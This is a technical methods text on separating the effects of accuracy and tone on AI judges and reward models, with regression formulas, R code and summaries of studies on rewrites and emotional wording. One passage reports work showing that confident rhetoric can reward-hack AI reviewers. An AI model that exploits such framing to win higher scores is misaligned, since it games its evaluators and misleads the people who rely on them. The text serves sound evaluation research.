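Their ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were worth only 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2. By the formula, even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation as those nine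 would be worth only $1/\rho$, or about 2.6.

Hossain and colleagues found that judges' errors were more correlated within model families on one dataset but slightly less correlated on another. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, which is high but lower than the correlation among the three leading models. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, so a varied panel probably needs judges that differ in strength as well as company.

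### Yes-or-no verdicts

A judge that only approves or rejects answers has no score to regress, and a straight line could predict approval rates below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression avoids this by predicting the log-odds of approval, where the odds are the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \beta_0 + tT + bV.$$

Take another invented judge, with these approval rates:

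| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% | 50% |
| Right | 75% | 90% |

Warm wording adds 25 percentage points for wrong answers and 15 for right ones, but it triples the odds in both cases, from 1/3 to 1 for wrong answers and from 3 to 9 for right ones. With truth and tone both coded 0 or 1, $b$ is $\log 3 = 1.10$ and $t$ is $\log 9 = 2.20$, and the equation needs no product term. Whether tone matters more for wrong answers depends on the scale, so a developer who cares about wrongly approved answers should report the percentages as well.

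The intercept no longer measures directional bias, because it is in log-odds and the true values are not. The developer can still calculate the bias by subtracting the 50% that were right from the 60% that were approved, which gives +10 percentage points.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the same influences. It describes a judge that says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, measures how far apart the evidence for right and wrong answers is, and the *criterion* $c$ measures how strict the threshold is. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas:

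$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here $H$ is the approval rate for right answers, $F$ is the approval rate for wrong ones, and $z$ converts a rate into the matching point on the standard normal curve. $d'$ is 1.35 for plain answers and 1.28 for warm ones, while $c$ is 0 for plain answers and −0.64 for warm ones. The judge distinguishes right from wrong almost as well when the wording is warm, but it approves both right and wrong answers more often.

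In these terms, truth force corresponds to sensitivity, and valence force corresponds to how much tone lowers the criterion. A product of truth and valence would represent a change in sensitivity. Probit regression, which resembles logistic regression but uses $z$ instead of log-odds, estimates these quantities directly. If the analyst codes wrong answers as −½ and right ones as ½, the slope on truth is $d'$ and the intercept is $-c$. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) is a tutorial on fitting such models.

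The judge's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, should stay the same throughout a comparison. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models across 168,000 trials and found that raising the temperature both increased sensitivity and shifted the criterion.

Scores from 1 to 10 cause a milder version of the problem with percentages. A right answer that already gets 9.5 has little room to gain from warmth, so tone can appear to help wrong answers more simply because the scale ends at 10. One of Zhu and colleagues' judges gave one model's answers an average score of 9.88. A cumulative-link model, which extends logistic regression to ordered categories, handles such scores better than a straight line, though a straight line is usually adequate when most scores are well away from the ends of the scale.

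### Choices between two answers

When a judge compares two answers, only their differences matter. Subtracting one answer's equation from the other's removes $b_0$. If A is the answer shown first, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = p + t\,(T_A - T_B) + b\,(V_A - V_B).$$

The new term $p$ is the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. Suppose $p = 0.3$, $t = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, with $t$ and $b$ now in log-odds per point. The judge compares the plain right answer with the warm wrong one from the first example. If the right answer comes first, the log-odds of choosing it are 0.3 + 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.7, a probability of 85%. If it comes second, the log-odds are −0.3 + 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.1, or 75%.

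The developer should show every pair in both orders. If the right answer always came first, $T_A - T_B$ would be 6 in every row, and the regression could not distinguish the truth force from the position term. The regression must also predict the judge's choice itself. Lukassen and colleagues fitted a logistic multilevel model to 100,668 altered prompts, but it predicted whether a verdict flipped, which shows how easily an alteration moves a judge but not whether the judge moved toward the better answer. The 972 items accounted for about 17% of the variation in flips, which is another reason to give items their own terms.

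Judges that report a probability for each option provide more information than judges that report only a verdict. The analyst can convert the probabilities to log-odds and use ordinary regression. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does this with a panel of judges, but its model has no terms for truth or valence. Each judge has a tendency to favor candidate A and a slope on a "shared item preference", which the model infers from the judges' own answers. If all the judges favor warm answers, that bias becomes part of the shared preference.

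### Reward models

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability of preference. For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that only the gap between the rewards of the two responses in a pair affects training, so adding 100 to every reward would change nothing. When both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, the added amount can even differ between prompts.

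The regression therefore has to give every prompt its own intercept, $c_x$:

$$r = c_x + tT + bV + E.$$

Directional bias can't be estimated from rewards, because a reward has no true zero from which to measure leniency. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't limit training to pairs with the same prompt, and argues for comparing responses across prompts. That would make reward differences between prompts meaningful, but the overall level would still be arbitrary.

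The size of a reward's unit can also differ between models, for example because a developer rescaled the rewards, so the quantity to compare is $b/t$, the number of truth points that one point of valence offsets. Suppose one reward model has $t = 0.30$ and $b = 0.24$, and another has $t = 1.50$ and $b = 0.60$. The second has the larger valence force, but its ratio is 0.4 and the first model's is 0.8, so tone affects the first model's rankings twice as much relative to truth. The ratio also allows comparison with judges that give verdicts, whose slopes are in log-odds. It becomes unstable when $t$ is close to zero and should always come with a confidence interval.

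A reward model normally returns the same number each time it scores a text, so repeated runs add nothing. The corresponding R code for one judge or one reward model is:

```r
# Yes-or-no verdicts: yes is 1 or 0
glmer(yes ~ truth_c + valence_c + (1 | question),
      family = binomial, data = d)

# Choices: first is 1 if the judge chose the answer shown first
glmer(first ~ truth_diff + valence_diff +
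        (0 + truth_diff + valence_diff || question),
      family = binomial, data = pairs)

# Rewards: one intercept per prompt
lm(reward ~ truth + valence + factor(question), data = rewards)
```

In the second model, the intercept is the position term. The third model's standard errors are too small if the effect of tone varies between questions, so the analyst should cluster them by question.

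### Models with no truth term

Many statistical models of AI judges break scores into sources of variation without comparing them with the truth. Zhu and colleagues' model is a clear example. For a given evaluated model, each score is the sum of

- the average score that the whole panel of judges would give that model;
- an effect of the question;
- an effect of the particular answer that the model happened to generate;
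- the judge's leniency or severity relative to the panel;
- a residual for everything else.

The judges' leniencies add up to zero by definition, so any bias they share becomes part of the panel's average. Suppose all five judges have a valence force of 0.4, and model X writes just as accurately as model Y but 4 points more warmly. Every judge gives X an extra 1.6 points. Because the judges agree perfectly, the variance model's estimate of judge bias is zero, and its estimate of X's quality is 1.6 points higher than Y's. A regression on truth and valence would attribute the 1.6 points to tone.

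A tone bias that only some judges have is also hard to detect. Zhu and colleagues give the example of one judge penalizing wordy answers more than another does, which their model counts as residual noise. They acknowledge both limits and treat the panel's average as a reference, not as the truth.

The model works well for its actual purpose, which is to reduce the influence of individual judges at low cost. CyclicJudge assigns judges to answers in rotation, so each judge scores an equal share and differences in leniency cancel out. With five judge calls per question, the top-ranked model under rotation differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of repetitions, compared with 51% for a single judge. With 50 calls, the figure for rotation fell to 0.2%. Leniency didn't transfer well between tests. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on general questions and one of the harshest on simulated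 therapy sessions.

A developer could save money by combining the rotation with a regression on truth and valence. Each judge should then score all four versions of the answer to every question it is assigned. Otherwise, the rotation could send one judge mostly warm answers and another mostly plain ones, and differences in leniency between the judges would look like effects of tone.

### How many questions to use

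The four-version design makes the calculation fairly simple. For each question, subtract the average of the two plain scores from the average of the two warm ones. If the random error in a score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the true effect of tone varies between questions with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the standard error of the average tone effect over $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{n}}.$$

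Plausible values might be $\sigma = 1.2$ and $\tau = 0.9$, which make the numerator 1.5². With 100 questions, the standard error is then 0.15 points. Dividing by the valence gap of 4 gives a standard error of about 0.04 for $b$. If the effect of truth varies by the same amount, the judge in the first example would have a ratio $b/t$ of 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.97.

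Smaller effects take many more questions to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting a tone effect of 0.3 points therefore takes about 200 questions, and detecting one of 0.15 points takes nearly 800. Yes-or-no verdicts contain less information than scores. At approval rates like those in the earlier table, detecting an average shift of 5 percentage points takes roughly 560 questions.

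Adding questions helps more than repeating runs, because repeated runs reduce $\sigma$ but leave $\tau$ unchanged. Ten runs on each of 100 questions would lower the standard error from 0.15 to about 0.10, while one run on each of 1,000 questions would lower it to 0.05. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about benchmark scores and recommend using as many different questions as possible before generating extra answers. But writing and checking rewrites costs much more than running a judge again, so two or three runs per output may still be worthwhile.

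The formula ignores the ends of the scale and the rounding of scores to whole numbers. A simulation can include both by generating artificial scores with a known tone effect and counting how often the test detects it:

```r
one_test <- function(n = 200, truth_force = 0.5, valence_force = 0.075,
                     sigma = 1.2, tau = 0.9) {
  d <- expand.grid(question = 1:n, truth = c(-3, 3), valence = c(-2, 2))
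  level <- rnorm(n, 0, 1)                      # some questions score higher
  slope <- rnorm(n, valence_force, tau / 4)    # tone effect varies
  score <- 6.3 + level[d$question] + truth_force * d$truth +
           slope[d$question] * d$valence + rnorm(4 * n, 0, sigma)
  score <- pmin(10, pmax(1, round(score)))     # whole numbers from 1 to 10
  effect <- tapply(score * sign(d$valence), d$question, sum) / 2
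  t.test(effect)$p.value < 0.05
}
mean(replicate(1000, one_test()))
```

A valence force of 0.075 over a gap of 4 gives a tone effect of 0.3 points, so the result should be close to 80%. A pilot with about 30 questions can give rough values of $\sigma$ and $\tau$ for the judge, as long as the judge scores each output at least twice. With only one score per output, random error and real differences between questions look the same.

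## Checking whether the tone coefficient measures bias

A judge that ignores tone can still get a positive valence force if the regression leaves out part of what makes an answer good and favorable wording tends to go with that part. Conversely, a scale with too little room at the top can hide a real response to tone.

### Noise in the ground truth

If human grades contain random error and better answers tend to sound warmer, the tone coefficient will include part of the judge's response to quality. When two answers have the same grade, the warmer one is probably slightly better, so a judge that measures quality accurately will score it higher.

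The size of the false effect follows from a short calculation. Write $Q$ for real quality and $T = Q + e$ for the grade, and standardize both $T$ and $V$. The reliability $r$ is the share of the variance in $T$ that comes from $Q$, so $Q$ has a variance of $r$. The error $e$ is unrelated to tone, so $Q$ has the same covariance with valence as $T$ does, which is $c$. Let the judge's score be $J = Q$, a slope of 1 on quality and no response to tone. Then $J$ has a covariance of $r$ with $T$ and of $c$ with $V$, and the fitted slopes have to reproduce both:

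$$t + bc = r, \qquad tc + b = c.$$

Solving these gives

$$t = \frac{r-c^2}{1-c^2}, \qquad b = \frac{c(1-r)}{1-c^2}.$$

With a reliability of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.4, $b$ is 0.12/0.84 = 0.14 when its true value is 0, and $t$ is 0.54/0.84 = 0.64 when its true value is 1. Random error in the judge's own scores would make these estimates less precise but would not shift them on average.

A larger test set makes the problem worse, because the false effect stays the same size while its standard error shrinks. If the judge's random error has a variance of 0.3, the false effect of 0.14 is about six standard errors from zero with 1,000 outputs. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate such a false effect with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They ran 10,000 simulations of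 120 days each and controlled for people's ratings of the heat, with a reliability of 0.40, instead of the temperature itself. Ice cream sales still "predicted" deaths in 92% of the simulations.

Human grades can be about that noisy. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average of 80 raters' second-language fluency scores had a reliability of 0.979, but a single rater's scores had a reliability of only 0.371. If real quality and tone were as closely related as in the example above, using one grader this noisy would give the unbiased judge a truth force of 0.31 and a valence force of 0.20. Averaging the grades of four such graders would raise the reliability to 0.70, and reaching 0.90 would take sixteen.

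The false effect vanishes when $c = 0$, as it is when the test set crosses truth with tone. But the estimate of $t$ still shrinks to $rt$, where $r$ is the reliability of the grades, so the ratio $b/t$ comes out too high. For a judge with $t = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, the true ratio is 0.8, but grades with a reliability of 0.7 would lower the estimate of $t$ to 0.35 and raise the ratio to 1.14. In a set with planted errors, the analyst can avoid this by dividing the difference between the average scores of right and wrong versions by the difference between their average grades, because random grading errors largely cancel out in those averages.

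Crossing doesn't help if the graders themselves react to tone. Suppose they add 0.2 points to the grade for each point of valence. The same judge's measured valence force is then 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, and a judge that ignores tone would get −0.1. Giving both versions the plain version's grade prevents this error.

### Correcting for unreliable grades

When truth and tone are correlated and the reliability is known, the analyst can reverse the calculation:

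$$t_{\text{corrected}} = t\,\frac{1-c^2}{r-c^2}, \qquad b_{\text{corrected}} = b - t\,\frac{c(1-r)}{r-c^2}.$$

These formulas treat valence as free of error. The reliability is usually uncertain, so Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of plausible values. For the judge above, with estimates of 0.64 and 0.14, the results are:

| Assumed reliability of the grades | Corrected truth force | Corrected valence force |
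|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.23 | −0.09 |

Even the sign of the valence force depends on which assumption is used here, so these data alone can't show whether the judge favors warm text. A valence force of 0.5 would have stayed clearly positive across the range of assumptions considered.

With several graders per answer, a structural equation model can replace the assumed reliability with an estimate based on how much the graders agree. Westfall and Yarkoni compared this method with ordinary regression on data from 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires. Both measure extraversion, which psychologists consider the same trait in each. Ordinary regression indicated that each extraversion score predicted many behaviors independently of the other, while the structural model almost never did. However, if the graders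 all like warm answers, that shared bias makes them agree more and inflates the reliability estimate.

### Merits that nobody measured

Favorable text may also be clearer or more helpful, and a judge may be right to reward that. Let $K$ be clarity, and suppose a judge responds to truth and clarity but not to tone:

$$J = b_0 + tT + kK + E.$$

If a judge adds $k$ points for each point of clarity and doesn't respond to valence directly, a regression that omits clarity can still show a valence force. When clarity rises by $d$ points on average for each one-point rise in valence, with truth held fixed, that force is $kd$. With $k = 0.5$ and $d = 0.4$, it is 0.2. Omitting a variable can also make the estimated accuracy negative. Hiring more people to grade correctness wouldn't help, because they would only measure correctness more precisely.

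One check is to have people rate the clarity and helpfulness of every version and add those ratings to the regression. If the valence force then falls from 0.2 to 0.05, most of the original value probably came from clarity. But if the clarity ratings are noisy, adding them removes only part of clarity's influence, for the reason given above. And if raters find warm answers clearer than they are, adding their ratings also removes some of the real tone bias. It is therefore safer to report the valence force with and without the ratings.

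Separate scores for each criterion can also help show whether tone biases a judge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, rewrote 120 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and had five language models review every version. Some rewrites presented the paper's novelty or evidence more assertively, others more cautiously. Scores for soundness and contribution moved more than scores for presentation, which should have moved most if the assertive versions had only been easier to read. This suggests that the reviewers took confident framing as a sign of better science. However, the rewriting models could also change captions, tables and the discussion of results, and the automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations and code. Changes in content could therefore explain some of the shift.

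### Rewrites that change more than tone

Rewriting the test texts to vary their tone breaks the natural link between tone and quality, but it can also create a new one. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that any edit to a text is a compound treatment, since even swapping one word changes syntax and word statistics along with meaning. Language models make this worse because they tend to change more than they are asked to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to make only grammar edits to human essays and found that the meaning still changed significantly.

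People don't always agree on whether a rewrite has kept the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers judged rewrites of 282 claims and accepted 81.8% as consistent with the originals. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.25. A human check will catch large changes in meaning, but the analysis still has to allow for smaller ones.

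Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a method for this, first released in 2024. It estimates how much an attribute such as sentiment changes a reward, in five steps:

1. Label each response in a dataset as positive or negative.
2. Ask a language model to give the response the opposite sentiment and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result back to the original sentiment.
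4. Score both rewrites with the reward model.
5. Subtract the negative rewrite's reward from the positive one's, and average over all responses.

The original's reward isn't used at all. GPT-4o, the rewriting model in these experiments, nearly always corrected typos, whichever way it was changing the sentiment. A comparison with the original would therefore mix the effect of tone with that of better spelling, while both rewrites have the corrected spelling. Suppose positive sentiment adds 0.4 to a reward and correcting typos adds 0.5:

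| Original | Its reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Original vs. first rewrite | First vs. second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with typos | 5.0 | Positive, 5.9 | Negative, 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Positive, with typos | 5.4 | Negative, 5.5 | Positive, 5.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The last two columns give the positive version's reward minus the negative version's. The single-rewrite estimate overstates the effect for negative originals and reverses its sign for positive ones. These errors cancel if the dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative originals, but with 80% negative originals the estimate would be 0.7.

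RATE gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the reward whether the text is positive or negative. They need only be the same on average. The method would fail if the rewriting model fixed typos only when making a text more positive, or if the reward model penalized typos only in negative texts.

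Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where they knew the approximate answer. They used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, so the length of a film review should hardly have affected the reward. They then selected reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. The ordinary comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

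The RATE paper measured the effect of sentiment itself on film reviews from IMDB and conversations from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training assistants. On both datasets, rewriting a text once gave substantially different estimates from rewriting it twice. The ordinary comparison of positive and negative texts gave a smaller estimate of sentiment's effect than RATE did, so confounding can hide a response to tone as well as exaggerate it. The reward models are from 2024, so these effect sizes are weak evidence about current models.

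Some of the HH-RLHF rewrites changed facts. One response listed what a criminal justice degree "is able to" prepare a student for, and the negative rewrite changed this to "unable to." The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the claim. Another rewrite changed popular vegetables to unpopular ones. Double rewriting can't remove this kind of error, because the false claim appears and disappears with the negative tone. The reward model may have been right to penalize the claim. Neutral questions also caused problems. For example, a question about folding clothes so that they are always the same size was rewritten with the phrase "annoyingly the same size." Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by hand and kept to datasets where sentiment was well defined.

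Later studies have mostly still compared rewrites with each other, but not always by rewriting twice. Li and colleagues produced two opposite versions of each paper directly from the original, so both had been rewritten once. Putting a paper's contributions up front raised the overall rating by 0.19 points on average, but working them into the narrative instead also raised it, by 0.05, which shows how much rewriting alone can affect a rating. Anyone testing only the first version would have attributed all 0.19 points to the emphasis, while the difference between the versions was 0.14. For tone, this design seems preferable to RATE when the developer can write both versions from a neutral answer, since one of RATE's versions has an extra round of editing.

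The measured effect also depends on which model does the rewriting. Under a strict reviewing prompt, presenting the evidence more emphatically raised ratings by 0.56 points when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the text and by 0.19 when GPT-5.5 did. The gap may be partly because one model made stronger changes. If two rewriters still give different valence forces per point of human-rated valence, at least one of them is probably changing something besides valence.

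*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several judges, divides the effect of a rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, and other side effects. Its analysis allows imperfect rewrites only if the last two parts are small compared with the first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used two AI judges to score rewrites from 1 to 10 on how well they changed the intended feature and left the rest alone. Both judges came from OpenAI, so they may have missed the same faults.

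### Curved effects and crowded scales

Even with perfect measures, fitting a straight line can produce a false valence force. Suppose equal numbers of answers are wrong, half right and fully right, with truth values of 0, 5 and 10. A strict judge ignores tone and scores them 2, 2 and 8. Their valence averages 3, 3 and 6, with a variance of 2 within each group. For the half-right answers, a straight line based on truth predicts both a higher score and a higher valence than they have. The regression therefore attributes part of their low score to their low valence and gives this judge a valence force of 0.4.

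Giving each level of truth its own intercept brings the estimate back to zero, and for finer scales a squared truth term often does the same. This error doesn't arise in a fully crossed set, where the average tone is equal at every level of truth. But if tone matters more for wrong answers than for right ones, the average effect still depends on the share of answers that are right. A tone effect of 3 points for wrong answers and 1 point for right ones averages 2 points when half the answers are right, but 1.4 when 80% are.

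Scores bunched near the top of the scale also distort the estimates. Suppose that, on a scale with no upper limit, a lenient judge would give right answers an average of 9 when plain and 10.5 when warm, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With a maximum of 10, the recorded averages are about 8.8 and 9.6, so the measured tone effect is 0.85 points instead of 1.5. For wrong answers, which average 5 when plain and 6.5 when warm, it remains 1.5. A judge that is two points stricter but responds to tone in the same way would show an effect of about 1.4 for right answers, and so look more biased than the lenient one. Similarly, a new prompt that makes a judge more lenient can make its tone bias seem to shrink even if its response to tone hasn't changed.

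Judges often, but not always, crowd their scores into a narrow part of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that two Qwen judges gave solutions to research-level mathematics problems scores heavily concentrated near 10 on a 10-point scale, while two GPT-OSS judges used most of the range. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges often gave more than 8 out of 10 to the responses people preferred and only slightly less to the ones they rejected. In repeated ratings of the same response, at least one in five also differed from the judge's most frequent score. When most scores lie within a point or two of each other, that much noise can easily hide a small tone effect.

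Some judges instead rarely give top scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 36.3% of human essay ratings were in the top two of five levels, but none of the five judges in one group used those levels for more than 9.3% of its ratings on any trait. If a judge squeezes all its scores toward the middle, the truth and valence forces shrink by the same proportion and $b/t$ stays the same, but a hard limit at one end of the scale doesn't preserve that ratio.

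Comparing rewrites with originals that the judge has already scored can produce a similar illusion. Li and colleagues found that emphatic presentation of the evidence raised ratings by 1.05 points for papers first rated 1 to 3 and lowered them by 0.19 for papers first rated 8 to 10. At least part of this is probably regression to the mean, because a paper with an unluckily low first score will tend to score higher the second time even if nobody changes it. Grouping the papers by human ratings instead showed no such trend, which fits that explanation. The analyst should therefore group outputs by measured truth or by a separate run of the judge, not by the baseline score.

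To check for crowding, the analyst should first plot a histogram of the scores for each of the four kinds of output. If more than a few percent of the scores are at the maximum, the analyst should switch to a cumulative-link model. Using harder questions will spread the scores out. Deleting the top scores would make the problem worse by removing the warm answers that gained the most. Changing the scale may help, but *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a scale's width, starting point and boundaries affect judges' scores and calibration, so every judge in a comparison should use the same scale. Equivalence tests can also mislead, because two versions that both reach the maximum will look equivalent whether or not they are. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) included equivalence tests among the methods they tested on simulated data with ceiling effects in *Robustness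 of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*.

### A routine for checking an estimate

Before testing a real judge, the analyst can create artificial ones with known forces and see whether the regression recovers them. This code reproduces the measurement-error example:

```r
recover <- function(truth_force, valence_force,
                    reliability = 0.7, overlap = 0.4, n = 800) {
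  valence <- rnorm(n)
  quality <- overlap * valence + rnorm(n, 0, sqrt(reliability - overlap^2))
  grade   <- quality + rnorm(n, 0, sqrt(1 - reliability))
  score   <- truth_force * quality + valence_force * valence +
             rnorm(n, 0, 0.5)
  coef(lm(score ~ grade + valence))[2:3]
}

rowMeans(replicate(1000, recover(1, 0)))               # 0.64 and 0.14
rowMeans(replicate(1000, recover(1, 0, overlap = 0)))  # 0.70 and 0
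rowMeans(replicate(1000, recover(0.5, 0.4)))           # 0.32 and 0.47
```

For a real evaluation, the analyst should replace the random valence and quality with the values in the test set, and round and cap the scores as the judge does. Useful judges to simulate include one that follows only truth, one that follows only tone, one that follows both, and one that dislikes warm text. If the estimates are wrong, the design or the regression is at fault, because the analyst knows exactly how each simulated judge behaves. However, a simulation includes only the problems the analyst anticipated, so it can't reveal, for example, that the rewriting model drops a caveat from every cheerful answer.

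Rewrites that should not affect the score can reveal some of those unknown problems, because the real judge scores them. The developer asks the rewriting model to rephrase each plain answer in an equally plain tone, changing about as many words as the favorable version does. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses a similar placebo for question answering. To measure how much a system gains from having the correct answer in its source text, it masks that answer, masks another passage in the same way, and subtracts the second effect from the first. If a favorable rewrite raises a judge's score by 0.6 points and a plain one raises it by 0.2, the best estimate of the tone effect is 0.4. Both effects are measured from the same original answer, so the analyst should calculate the difference for each question and base the standard error on those differences. This test will still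 miss any unintended change that occurs only in favorable rewrites.

The developer should report the final estimate alongside others that use different measures of truth and valence. The developer might replace expert grades with checks of the final answer, or human ratings of tone with those of a language model that isn't under test. To make the results comparable, the developer can convert each valence force into the points that a typical favorable rewrite adds. Suppose the estimate is 1.6 points with human ratings, 1.5 with a language model's and 0.5 with a word list. The 0.5 isn't strong evidence of a smaller bias, because random error in a measure of valence pulls its slope toward zero. Dividing the average score difference by the average valence difference, as with truth, avoids that shrinkage. If the result changes a lot when only the measure of truth changes, noisy or tone-sensitive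 grades are a more likely explanation.

A correction for tone should also work on outputs that weren't used to estimate it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested a correction for severity this way in AI essay grading. It estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays and subtracted it from the scores of the other half. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places when ranked by agreement with human graders, but the largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. For tone, the developer can subtract the estimated effect of tone from the scores of held-out outputs and compare the results with human grades of overall quality, provided that tone didn't sway the graders. If agreement improves, the coefficient was probably measuring bias. If it gets worse, the judge was probably rewarding something of value that came with the favorable wording.

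## What tests of AI judges and reward models have found about tone

Researchers usually test the effect of tone by rewriting an answer in a new tone and counting how often a judge's choice between two answers changes. Directional bias, a judge's overall tendency to score too high or too low, cancels out in these choices because it affects both answers equally. What the tests show about the influence of accuracy (the truth force) and favorable tone (the valence force) depends on which answer is rewritten and how the two answers already differed.

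### Emotional versions of correct answers

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran the bias tests of CALM, the benchmark from *Justice or Prejudice?*, on seven language models and eight typed decision models. For each of the 150 math and science questions in the tone test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers that reach the correct result, one clear and the other muddled or sloppy. One of the worse answers, about the price of a pen, ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude." GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote every answer in four tones (cheerful, sad, angry and fearful), with instructions to keep its content, length and conclusion. The model being tested compares each emotional version with the original version of the other answer to the same question.

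The researchers sent every original prompt twice to see how often verdicts change by chance. The *excess* is the share of verdicts that change after the rewrite minus the share that change on repetition. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed 29% of its verdicts after the rewrites and almost none on repetition, an excess of 29 points.

The excess can understate the effect of tone for an erratic judge, because a random change can undo one that tone caused. Suppose chance changes 10 verdicts in 100 and tone changes 20. About 2 verdicts change twice and so end up unchanged. The test then records 18 + 8 = 26 changes, which is an excess of 16 over the 10 expected by chance, instead of 20. This hardly matters here, because every judge repeated at least 97% of its verdicts on these questions.

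| Judge | Excess from tone (points) | Excess from swapping positions (points) | Accuracy with plain answers | Accuracy when the better answer is emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | 37 | 87% | 71% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 30 | 21 | 99% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 3 | 94% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 3 | 97% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 1 | 98% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 6 | 99% | 30% |
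| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 6 | 97% | 27% |
| Typed decision models (median) | 29 | 14.5 | 99% | 42% |

"Accuracy" here means choosing the clearer answer. The excess makes the effect look milder than the last column does because it averages the cases where the better answer was emotional with those where the worse answer was, and emotion in the worse answer changed almost nothing. When the better answer was emotional, every judge except GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it less than half the time.

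A judge's uncertainty is a poor warning sign of tone bias. Adding emotional wording to the better answer flipped about half of the verdicts that typed decision models had given with a probability above 90%. In most of the study's other tests, only 3% of such confident verdicts flipped. A developer who sends only uncertain verdicts to a second judge would therefore miss many of these errors.

### Judges penalize even cheerful answers

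The results for each tone show that the judges were not rewarding favorable text. These are the medians when the better answer carried the emotion:

| Tone of the better answer | 2026 language models: verdicts unchanged | Typed decision models: verdicts unchanged | Typed decision models: change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 56% | 67% | −0.29 |
| Sad | 25% | 31% | −0.56 |
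| Angry | 20% | 38% | −0.47 |
| Fearful | 24% | 27% | −0.58 |

A cheerful tone on the better answer overturned fewer verdicts than the other tones did, but it still overturned 44% of those of a typical 2026 language model. With the same tones on the worse answer, 98% or 99% of verdicts stayed the same. A strong preference for cheerfulness would have shifted some verdicts toward the worse answer, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed because the judges preferred the clearer answer by such a wide margin.

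This pattern would mislead an analyst who fits a straight line to valence. Code the three negative tones as −1, plain as 0 and cheerful as 1, with equally many answers at each level. The probability changes for the typed decision models are then about −0.54, 0 and −0.29, and the slope of the best straight line is

$$\frac{-0.29-(-0.54)}{2} = 0.125.$$

The regression would give a positive valence force even though the judges prefer plain text to cheerful text. Adding the square of valence corrects this by making the change in probability $0.125V - 0.415V^2$. The first term is a mild preference for positive over negative emotion, and the second is a much larger penalty for emotion of any kind. A test with only cheerful and sad versions would detect only the first.

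Some of the penalty may be deserved. One angry rewrite begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and the judging prompt asks about helpfulness, so it is reasonable to judge that answer less helpful. So large a penalty for cheerfulness is harder to justify, unless the cheerful versions were also less clear. The two original answers differed mainly in clarity, and Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have reduced it. They added no human ratings that could show whether it did.

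Differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether tone flipped a language model's verdict, so some rewrites flipped almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Either the judges are all sensitive to the same changes in tone or certain rewrites made the answer itself worse, and agreement among judges doesn't show which.

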